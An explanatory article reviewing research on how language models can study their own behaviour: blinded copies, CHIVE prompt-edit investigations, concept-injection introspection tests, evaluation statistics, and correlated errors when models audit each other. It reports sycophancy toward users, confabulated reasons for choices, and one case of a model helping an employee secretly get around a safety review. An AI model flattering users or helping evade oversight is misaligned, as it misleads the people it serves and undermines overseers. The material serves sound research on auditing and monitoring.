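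Suppose the copy says "yes" 70% of the time. If the model repeats a "yes" 95% of the time and turns a "no" into a "yes" 10% of the time, its final rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5%, almost the same as the copy's. The real models followed the copy often enough that their answers were closer to the blinded ones than without any instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. So the models could use the result of a well-designed experiment, but their own queries suggest that they were much worse at designing one.

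### Overruling the copy

Blinding also reduced sycophancy, though less completely. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, with an account from each side. They gave the model both accounts in every prompt and asked it to choose between them, changing only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side". A model that judged the dispute on its merits would support the same person either way.

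Relabelling one side as the user's raised Qwen's support for it by 16.1 logits on average, and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 was biased against the user in a few. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user by 5.9 logits. Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user whatever the instruction.

For the blinded copies, Christian and Mazor replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D's side". Both models usually accepted the copy's verdict, but more often when it favoured the user. Qwen accepted 94% of favourable verdicts and 89% of unfavourable ones, and GPT-4.1 accepted 83% and 76%. Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone.

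The experiment shows that both models departed from the copy's verdict and in which direction, which is more than a self-report could establish. The counts do not establish Christian and Mazor's further conclusion that both models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic because they sided with the user despite having an unbiased verdict in front of them. A model that gives some weight to the copy's verdict and some to its own reading of the dispute, which leans towards the user, will accept verdicts that favour the user more often, even without any intention to flatter. GPT-4.1 also overruled 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user, so much of its overruling had nothing to do with siding with the user.

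### Finding out which part of the prompt matters

Christian and Mazor knew in advance what information to remove. More often, an investigator sees a strange reply and has to work out what in the prompt caused it. CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the automated system behind Karvonen and colleagues' prediction tests, does this in four steps.

1. Sample. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each at a temperature of 1.
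2. Screen. An investigator model reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new replies and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments, some of them to rule out other explanations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for each reply.
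4. Verify. A judge model reads the experiments and rates how well they support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation data include only investigations with an average rating of at least 8.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation. Otherwise, the investigator could redefine the behaviour after seeing which edits had an effect.

One investigation concerned a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B usually claimed that it returned 2 to 9. The investigator tried these edits, among others:

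| Edit | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 1 of 30 |
| Rename only max, to a | 5 of 30 |
| Rename only min, to offset | 2 of 30 |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 17 of 30 |
| Remove the surrounding code | 28 of 30 |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 13 of 30 |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 22 of 30 |

Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggested, even though it traced the arithmetic correctly in the same reply.

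For all the evaluation data, Claude Opus 4.6 investigated other models, Gemma and two Qwen models, rather than itself. In one run that produced training data, Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, with fewer edits and only 10 replies per edit. The same procedure works in both cases because the rates come from running the target, whichever model proposes the edits. But the investigator chooses which behaviours to study and which edits to try, so the results with Opus do not show how well a model investigates itself.

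Running copies can also reveal causes that a model's visible reasoning leaves out. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 replies, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in 4 of 30 replies. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, Qwen gave a plausible reason for a choice that depended mostly on position.

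### Reading activations instead

Looking inside the model might avoid this sampling. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into a few labelled features. All three had helped auditors find planted dispositions, which are behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model.

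Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test in which Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether edits would change Gemma's behaviour, but let it use a tool up to five times per edit. It scored 81.4% from the text alone and between 80.8% and 81.2% with the tools. The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of them.

The tools' output changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, but the improvements and new mistakes roughly cancelled out. The output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the text, but did not connect them. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

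Karvonen and colleagues note several limits to this result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal signs. They also had to use behaviours that an investigator could check by editing the prompt, whereas activation-reading tools are most useful when no such check exists. They did not test tools that analyse the weights, and they did not let Opus alter the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. They advise treating causal claims from activation-reading tools as suggestive. When an investigator can test a claim by editing the prompt, it makes sense to do so.

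### What a copy has in common with the original

A fresh-context copy has the same weights as the original, unless the developer has changed the model behind the name. It has the same conversation, system prompt (the standing instructions that users rarely see), tools, stored memories and settings only if whoever runs the copy supplies them.

Leaving out the system prompt or list of tools can remove the behaviour under study. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". In another, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as a default value in the description of a different tool. When the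 investigator changed the default, Gemma stopped using that name. A copy without the same system prompt or list of tools would probably have behaved normally in both cases.

The acceptable differences between a model and its copy depend on the question. Christian and Mazor wanted the copy to have a different context because the original contained the biasing information. But to find out why it gave a certain reply an hour into a conversation, a model has to send the copy the entire conversation up to that point, with one change. A copy might also detect that it is in an experiment, and this alone could change its behaviour.

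Even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, GPT-4.1's token probabilities varied so much between identical calls that Christian and Mazor averaged them over 50 calls for each prompt.

### How many copies are enough?

Suppose a model tests whether it is more likely to abandon a correct answer when the objecting user claims to be a teacher. It runs 30 copies without the claim and 12 of them give in. With the claim, 21 of 30 give in. The difference is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, but another 60 copies would probably give a different figure. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures this variation, is:

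standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= √(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.7 × 0.3/30) ≈ 0.122

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.122 ≈ 0.06 to 0.54

The claim might therefore have a small effect or a very large one. If the rates stayed the same, running 120 copies of each version would make the interval half as wide, from about 0.18 to 0.42.

This formula is an approximation, justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), that works best with large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it tends to make intervals too narrow. In simulations of a single rate, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 observations. The formula fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If none of 30 copies gives in, it returns an interval of zero width, as if the model could never give in. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives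 that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0 to about 11% in this case.

### Testing many edits

An investigator who tries enough edits will eventually find one that seems to work. Suppose a model tests 15 edits that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

Each test would need a threshold of about 0.34% instead of 5% to bring the overall chance of a false positive back down to 5%. At that threshold, the interval for the teacher claim widens to about −0.06 to 0.66. If the claim came from the best of 15 edits, the result is compatible with no effect, so a self-study needs to report every edit tried.

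This adjustment is called the Šidák correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for sets of intervals, based on simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. For p-values with at least 30 items, Arawjo favours the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for how the tests are related and so misses fewer real effects.

The tests in a CHIVE investigation are not independent, because they share a baseline, the original 30 replies. If the behaviour happened to be unusually common in those replies, every edit will appear to reduce it. The screening step makes this more likely, since it selects behaviours that are common in those same replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 20% has about a 13% chance of reaching the 30% threshold by luck. An investigator could avoid this by rerunning the original prompt after choosing the behaviour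 and using the new replies as the baseline.

Karvonen and colleagues instead protect their evaluation data by counting an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changes the rate by at most 15. They also rerun the edits and discard those whose effects do not recur. If two versions both had a true rate of 50%, a gap of at least 50 points would arise by chance in about one in 7,000 comparisons with 30 replies per version. With 10 replies per version, as in Qwen3.5-397B's investigation of itself, it would arise in about 4% of comparisons. However, the 50-point threshold also excludes moderate effects like that of the teacher claim.

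More copies do not correct a biased scorer. Suppose the true rate is 40% with and without an edit, but the edit makes replies longer and the scorer tends to mistake long replies for the behaviour. If it wrongly flags 10% of the other replies before the edit and 30% after it, the measured rates will be 46% and 58%. With enough copies, this false difference will become highly significant. Arawjo found that good agreement between a model judge and human raters reduced the risk for yes-or-no scores but did not eliminate it. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the replies and use it to estimate the judge's error. In its simplest form:

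corrected rate = judge's rate on all replies + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

CHIVE relies on Sonnet's labels, so scoring mistakes could explain its smaller differences. A drop from 26 errors to 1 is probably too large for such mistakes to explain.

### Why an effect is not yet an explanation

An edit to a prompt can have a real effect that means very little. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and a version with "R.A." and "a great man". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% of the time to the other. They collected 168,700 replies to each question, so chance can't account for the difference, but few users would think they had asked two different questions.

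Acharyya and colleagues therefore propose comparing an edit with a set of rewordings that should make no difference. They measure how far the edited prompt's rate is from the nearest rate in that set, and count the edit as meaningful only if the gap is large enough. In the teacher example, the model would also reword the objection in several ways without mentioning a teacher. If one rewording produced a rate of 65%, the 70% for the teacher claim would no longer stand out. Their test covers yes-or-no replies. For open-ended replies, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) converts each reply into a numerical representation of its meaning, then reports how far an edit shifts the replies and whether that shift exceeds their normal variation.

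An edit may also change more than the investigator intended. Christian and Mazor adapted their scenarios from an older set written by a language model, and found that 91% of the groups of prompts meant to differ only in race also differed in other ways. In one scenario, a Black woman applying to join the military "while young, has great potential", while the white woman's version left out "while young". They rebuilt the scenarios from templates to remove these differences. A model that writes its own prompt edits could easily introduce similar differences.

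Several causes can work together, so that it makes no sense to divide the effect between them. Renaming only max prevented 21 of Gemma's 26 errors, and renaming only min prevented 24. These add up to 45, far more than 26, because the combination of the two names caused the errors. An investigator who had tested only one name would have attributed too many of the errors to it.

The written explanation can also claim more than the counts support. The investigator marked as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug in order to stay helpful, yet asking for bugs halved the errors, from 26 to 13. The parameter names clearly had a larger effect, but the result does not rule out a smaller effect from Gemma avoiding criticism of the code. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as ground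 truth.

They also use "explanation" to mean only a claim about behaviour that an investigator can test by editing the prompt. Renaming the parameters shows that Gemma's answer depends on their names, but not what computation inside Gemma produces the error or what in its training led to that computation.

The edits also don't show how Gemma handles misleading names in general, because they all started from the same prompt. A broader claim would require testing other functions with other misleading names. In another investigation, a model converting code to MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work, replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The sine wave also appeared when the investigator tried other MATLAB prompts, but never when the model was converting code to R or JavaScript.

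## Can a model report what is happening inside it?

If models could accurately report the computation that prompt edits don't reveal, an investigator could ask them about it, but the replies are hard to check. When a model claims that it was torn between two answers, nobody has a record of its internal state in those terms, so a true report looks the same as an invented one.

### Planting a known thought

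A language model computes each token's activations in a series of layers, often several dozen, each adding to the results of the one before. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Pushing the activations in the direction for bread, which researchers call *steering*, makes the model more likely to write about bread.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, turned steering into a test of self-reports. He calls the method *concept injection*. Anthropic, where he works, first published the study in 2025. It works as follows:

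1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents what is distinctive about bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
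4. On some trials, add the bread vector at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its reply. On the others, add nothing.

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

The prompt is the same on every trial and never mentions bread. The experimenter knows which trials had an injection and which concept was injected, and so can check whether the model's report is correct.

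A correct report can still be trivial. Suppose someone steers a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because the steering makes that word likely. Lindsey therefore set four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. The state must influence the report internally, so inferring it from earlier output does not count, as when Gemini judged its temperature from its replies. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state, and not merely be more likely to produce a certain word.

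The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. His yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence. The bread vector has no obvious connection to the word "yes", so a model that outputs "yes" only when something has been added seems to have registered the addition in some form.

### How often it works

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies, so the scorer came from the same family as the models tested.

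The failures varied. When Lindsey injected "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was in a later layer, the model began to deny detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then changed its answer, apparently because it had learned about the injection by reading its own output. Stronger injections often produced nonsense, such as a claim that fruit and vegetables were good for it.

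To check whether injections simply make a model say "yes" more often, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The injections did not increase its "yes" answers. The results did depend heavily on explaining the experiment to the model. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

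Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a self-study might ask. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it, then asked whether it had meant to write it. Opus usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the bread vector into its activations before that word, Opus tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. The experiment also shows that an injection can produce a false report of an intention, since Opus had not chosen the word in either case.

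### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At each model's best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama in 31.7%. These figures leave out garbled and irrelevant replies, which were common at high injection strengths. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so an underlying false-alarm rate of 9% for Qwen or 5% for Llama could have produced the same result.

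The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of usable replies at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant, concrete nouns, regardless of which concept was injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

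Even the correct names may not come from introspection. Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, before it began to reply. It still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections were in the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 15 to 43 words rather than about 12. This suggests that Qwen detected a disturbance early on, and that continued steering then sometimes pushed it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible story.

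Lederman and Mahowald's control questions make even the detection results look less secure. With an injection at one of the better settings, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still find an effect at some layers, where Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made any of these false claims. A study with only simple factual questions as controls would have missed the problem, though such questions can reveal it in smaller models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections pushed small models towards "yes" on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

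### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation that produces these reports. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent check on his work. The team studied Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts and described two groups of internal features.

*Gate* features promote the answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers* in earlier layers respond to disturbances in particular directions. An injection activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on many of the same gates, which would explain how a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it.

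Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected no concept but set the gates to the values an injection would have produced, Gemma claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. When the reply already began with a claim of detection, the rate at which Gemma named the right concept fell from 57.7% to 46.2%.

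The ability to tell whether a thought was present appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Before its conversational training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Training also seems to make models say "yes" too rarely. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They then trained a single vector to improve reporting, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly made Gemma more likely to report what it could already detect.

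A model's denial is weak evidence that nothing has happened inside it. The wording of the prompt alone can greatly change how often a model detects something. Macar and colleagues cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

### Altered activations or an odd prompt?

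*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) objects that these tests cannot distinguish awareness of an injection from a general sense that something is odd. Every trial with an injection is unusual and every trial without one is normal, so a model that detects only oddness will get the same score as one that is aware of the injection.

Researchers added trials with no injection but an odd "gaslight" prompt, such as a statement that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and wanted to relate everything to it. When the only options were an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, much as Claude had. But they also classified gaslight prompts as injections.

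That mistake might be understandable, since the models had no option for a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues added one. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported anything in either version of the test. The Claude models that Lindsey used might do better, but Singh and colleagues could not test them because outsiders cannot alter their activations. Some of the errors may also reflect a preference for one of the options. But if a model cannot tell an altered activation from a strange instruction, its report is weak evidence of what caused whatever it has noticed.

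Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard for introspection, which requires the model to represent its own states as states. They argue that even success with all three options would not establish this. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a total exceeded some threshold would be right most of the time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They regard evidence about internal mechanisms, such as the circuit in Gemma, as a first step towards settling the question.

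For self-study, it matters more whether reports distinguish the states an investigator cares about. A smoke alarm that also responds to steam is useful if someone checks for a fire, even though it represents neither smoke nor itself. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) addresses the need for a better control in models that process images by changing the image and the injection independently.

### Predicting one's own activations

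Another way to test internal reports is to measure something in a model's activations and ask the model to predict the measurement. In a study that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Ji-An and colleagues did this with sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", labelled by whether they describe an ethical violation. They trained a classifier to recover these labels from the model's activations, then split the sentences into two groups by the classifier's scores. After seeing some sentences with their groups, the model could often tell which group a new sentence belonged to.

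The model can do well without knowledge of its own activations. The groups largely follow the ethical labels, so it can read the sentence and judge whether the action was wrong.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new classifier still used the model's activations to assign each sentence to a group, but the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the text. A model with good access to its activations could in principle still learn to predict the groups. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always choosing the larger group.

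The drop shows that the models did not need access to their activations to succeed at the original task. It does not show that they have no such access, because the relabelled task may simply be harder to learn from examples. Ji-An and colleagues had also defined groups without using the ethical labels, by taking the directions in which the activations varied most. Simple classifiers given only the input, before any of the model's layers had processed it, predicted these groups as well as the model did.

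The same problem arose in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model read false evidence, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict on a three-level scale how strongly its activations favoured the true or the false answer. Gemma's predictions for the true answer were right 48% of the time. A classifier that received only the input representations of the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome"), with no indication of a conflict, was right 57% of the time. This classifier serves as an observer baseline, though it is far simpler than another language model.

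### Detecting meaningless disturbances

A disturbance with no meaning avoids some of these problems, because it cannot steer the model towards the right word. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight open models two ordinary sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences, either by adding random numbers (noise) or by setting a random selection of values to zero (dropout). When the disturbance was strong enough, every model could identify the affected sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

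When asked instead which sentence was about animals, the models still answered correctly more than 95% of the time across a range of disturbances they could detect, so they were not simply choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. For most models, Fornasiere and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the model was choosing whichever sentence seemed less probable. That answers one version of the objection about oddness, but a model might still confuse a disturbed sentence with one that was strange in some other way.

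When given only one sentence and a yes-or-no question, models reported a disturbance in up to 12.6% of trials that had none. When the disturbances were strongest, most models said "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. They had more trouble telling the two apart. Without examples, only two of the eight models, both versions of Qwen, became more accurate at naming the type of disturbance as it grew stronger. These results largely match Lederman and Mahowald's finding with concepts that models can often tell that something has changed but not what.

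Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to locate a disturbance. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 which one they had altered. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the sentence from OLMo's activations just before it answered. OLMo's developers have published copies saved at many stages of its training, so Rubin and colleagues could track how both the model's answers and the probe's changed over training.

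| Stage of OLMo's training | Probe correct | OLMo correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was easy to extract long before OLMo could report it. Some of it was present even in untrained networks with random weights, where probes found the right sentence 31.5% of the time with the strongest injections, compared with 11.5% without an injection. A correct report may therefore require little more than reading a trace that the network's design leaves behind, and need not involve any wider ability to inspect reasoning.

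A wrong report also does not show that the information is missing. Moving the injection in the same released OLMo model from the first layer to a slightly later one reduced the model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%, while the probe still reached 83.1%. The injections were also four times the typical size of the activations, so the smaller changes that occur in ordinary use may be much harder to report.

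### Using internal reports in a self-study

Suppose a model reports 20% of real disturbances and raises a false alarm 3% of the time, which is about the highest rate compatible with no false alarms in 100 trials. If half the trials contain a disturbance, as in a typical experiment, a "yes" is quite informative:

P(disturbance given "yes") = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 87%

A "no" only reduces the probability from 50% to about 45%. In ordinary use, unusual internal states may be much rarer. If they occur in 1% of conversations, the same "yes" means much less:

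P(disturbance given "yes") = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 6%

The false-alarm rate would have to be far lower for such reports to be reliable by themselves. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 control trials with no false alarms, many more than were reported in any of these concept-injection studies.

A model's report could still help an investigator choose which conversations to examine. Suppose a model abandons a correct answer after a user objects, then reports that something unusual happened as it read the objection. The investigator could test edited versions of that conversation. The model might also say that it gave in because the user sounded like an expert, but none of these experiments shows that a model can report such a reason accurately. They tested whether models could notice a vector or random noise that researchers had added, and Lindsey cautions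 that it is unclear how his results carry over to natural conditions.

Before relying on a model's reports about its internal states, an investigator should measure their accuracy on the same model with the same wording. This means running trials with known injections into the model's activations, normal trials, and trials with odd prompts but no injection. A model that can only send prompts to copies of itself cannot run the injection trials, because it has no access to the copies' activations.

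## How does shared training distort the results?

A model that can only send prompts to copies of itself has to learn from their replies, and another copy is the obvious choice to label them. If the model treats a hedged reply to an objection as standing firm, it will do so when it answers as the subject, when it writes the scoring instructions and when it scores the replies, so the study will report too little sycophancy.

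Discussions of this problem often confuse three different faults. *Correlated error* means that two models are wrong about the same items more often than expected by chance. *Self-preference* means that a model judges its own output more leniently than equally good output from another model. *Shared standards* means that the scorer reads the reply correctly but accepts something that an outsider would count as a fault.

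A study can have any one of these problems without the others. Two models can make the same mistakes without favouring anyone's work. A scorer may be equally lax with every model's replies, so comparing how it scores its own work and other models' work would not reveal the laxness.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

Suppose two scorers each miss 20% of the replies in which the subject gave way. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they tend to miss the same replies, the share is larger. For two scorers who each miss a share m, with a correlation of ρ between their errors:

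share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m(1 − m) is the variance of one scorer's record, counting 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Multiplying it by ρ gives the amount by which joint misses exceed m². With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.6:

0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%

The second scorer now catches only 32% of the replies the first one missed, instead of 80%, so more than three times as many get past both.

Checking how often the scorers agree doesn't help, because correlated errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. Each scorer is right on 80% of these replies in either case, but the two would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent and on 87% at ρ = 0.6. An investigator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore prefer the correlated pair.

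Correlation also limits the benefit of adding scorers. If every pair of scorers has the same correlation ρ, averaging the labels of n scorers removes as much random error as averaging those of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent scorers. At ρ = 0.6, ten scorers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand to about 1.7.

Correlation doesn't have to come from shared training, because some faults are hard for anyone to see. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, asked models to audit short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The sample included 110 defective functions that had passed the tests shown to the auditors but failed hidden ones. Repeated readings by three models, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, left 57 of them unflagged. For 44 of those 57, two model raters judged that the written specification never settled what the hidden tests required.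 An auditor from any developer would struggle with such cases. (One of the raters was the agent that had run the study, so the explanation itself needs an independent check.)

The informative comparison is therefore between how much a model's findings overlap across two attempts and how much they overlap with another model's.

### Do other models find different faults?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made this comparison with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. Opus and models from other developers reviewed the pieces, and software matched their findings to the planted errors. The overlap between two reviews is the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found.

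| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sessions | 55.1% |
| Opus in a fresh session and Opus in the original conversation | 59.9% |
| Opus in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Opus in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Clearing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Opus found, but switching to another model did. Starting a copy with a fresh context can therefore remove the influence of an earlier conversation, but the copy will probably miss most of the same errors as the original.

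Unequal ability could explain part of the difference between models. If one reviewer finds 60 errors and another finds 30, their overlap can't exceed 50%, even if all 30 are among the 60. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer of the planted errors than Opus did, which would lower its overlap.

Song also found that one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two by Opus caught 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, which beat them by 4.1 percentage points on the items where Song could compare them, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.3. The GPT-5.4 review in the mixed pair caught 64 errors, whereas the three rounds of Opus reviews caught 56, 37 and 29. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Opus reviews may therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two developers' models. The matching software may also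 have undercounted Opus's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of Opus's reviews were in English.

Song's counts allow a rough estimate of ρ. Opus missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The formula, adapted for unequal miss rates, gives a correlation of about 0.31, so their misses were far from independent even though the models come from different developers.

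Kim and colleagues (2025), whose results Song summarises, found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match one time in three. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's. However, multiple-choice questions allow only a few wrong answers, so the 60% figure may not apply to judgments of open-ended replies.

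Having a different model audit the work can still help. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had agents set up software for testing other agents, then had an audit agent check the screenshots, logs and setup files. For ten applications, the researchers compared audits by the model that had done the setup with audits by a different model. Both models caught every critical issue, but the different model found an average of 2.1 more issues per application, mostly of low or moderate severity.

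One of the applications was OpenELIS, a system for medical laboratories. The model that had set it up accepted the patient data as realistic. The other model read the script that loaded the data and found that someone had written the values in by hand, although the comments listed a real source. It's hard to tell how much of this advantage came from using a different model. A more thorough auditor would also have found more issues, and a second audit by the same model might have too.

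### Checks that share no training

Ordinary code isn't trained, so it has no training in common with the subject. Dong tested a model auditor and a program on 140 data files with known faults. The program, which followed rules written from the documentation, flagged 92 of the files. The model flagged 65, and at least one of the two flagged 112. The correlation between their misses, calculated as before, was only about 0.07.

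The program and the model caught different errors. The model noticed mixed units and swapped columns that the program missed, because it considered what the values meant. For instance, it argued that three atoms with radii spanning 135 picometres could not have a mean radius of 1.6 picometres. Someone had converted that value to ångströms. But the model never noticed duplicated rows or a shuffled target column, which take systematic comparison across many rows to find.

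Code can also miss a fabrication if all the files it compares contain it. In another of Dong's tests, a program checked whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the log. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code. Two of those 23 flags were based on wrong calculations.

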